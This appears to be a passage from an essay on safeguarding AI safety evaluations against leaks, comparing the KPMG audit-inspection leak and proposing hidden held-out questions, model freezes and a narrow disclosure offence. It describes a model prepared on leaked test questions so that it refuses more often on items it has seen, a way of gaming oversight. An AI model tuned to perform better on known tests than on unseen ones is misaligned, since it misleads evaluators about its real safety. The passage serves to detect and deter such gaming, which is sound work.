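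Replacing a whole test could take an AI evaluator months of specialists' time. The evaluator can get much of the same protection by writing more questions than it needs and hiding a random half from secondees and anyone about to leave. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 200 harmful requests that a departed engineer had seen, but only 80% of 200 that she hadn't. The gap of 18 percentage points is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator would know that somebody had prepared the model for the test, but not who had leaked the questions. The PCAOB's ten replacement inspections served the same purpose, but they took place only after KPMG had confessed.

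KPMG adopted another protection that doesn't make recruitment harder. It now locks its audit files within two business days of signing a report, which makes a later leak much less useful. A developer could likewise hand over a fixed version of its model before the evaluator chooses its questions. That would prevent last-minute changes, although the developer might already have used questions it learned from an earlier round.

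After the KPMG case, American prosecutors would probably struggle to treat a government evaluator's unpublished questions as property because, like the information leaked in that case, they are valuable mainly for overseeing companies. A rival's training method has obvious commercial value, so trade secrets law would be easier to use against someone who leaked it. Legislators who want to protect the tests would need to create a specific offence of disclosing them. They would have to define it narrowly, because an engineer who fears prosecution for a careless remark about general methods may turn down a secondment, or return from one and tell her colleagues nothing.
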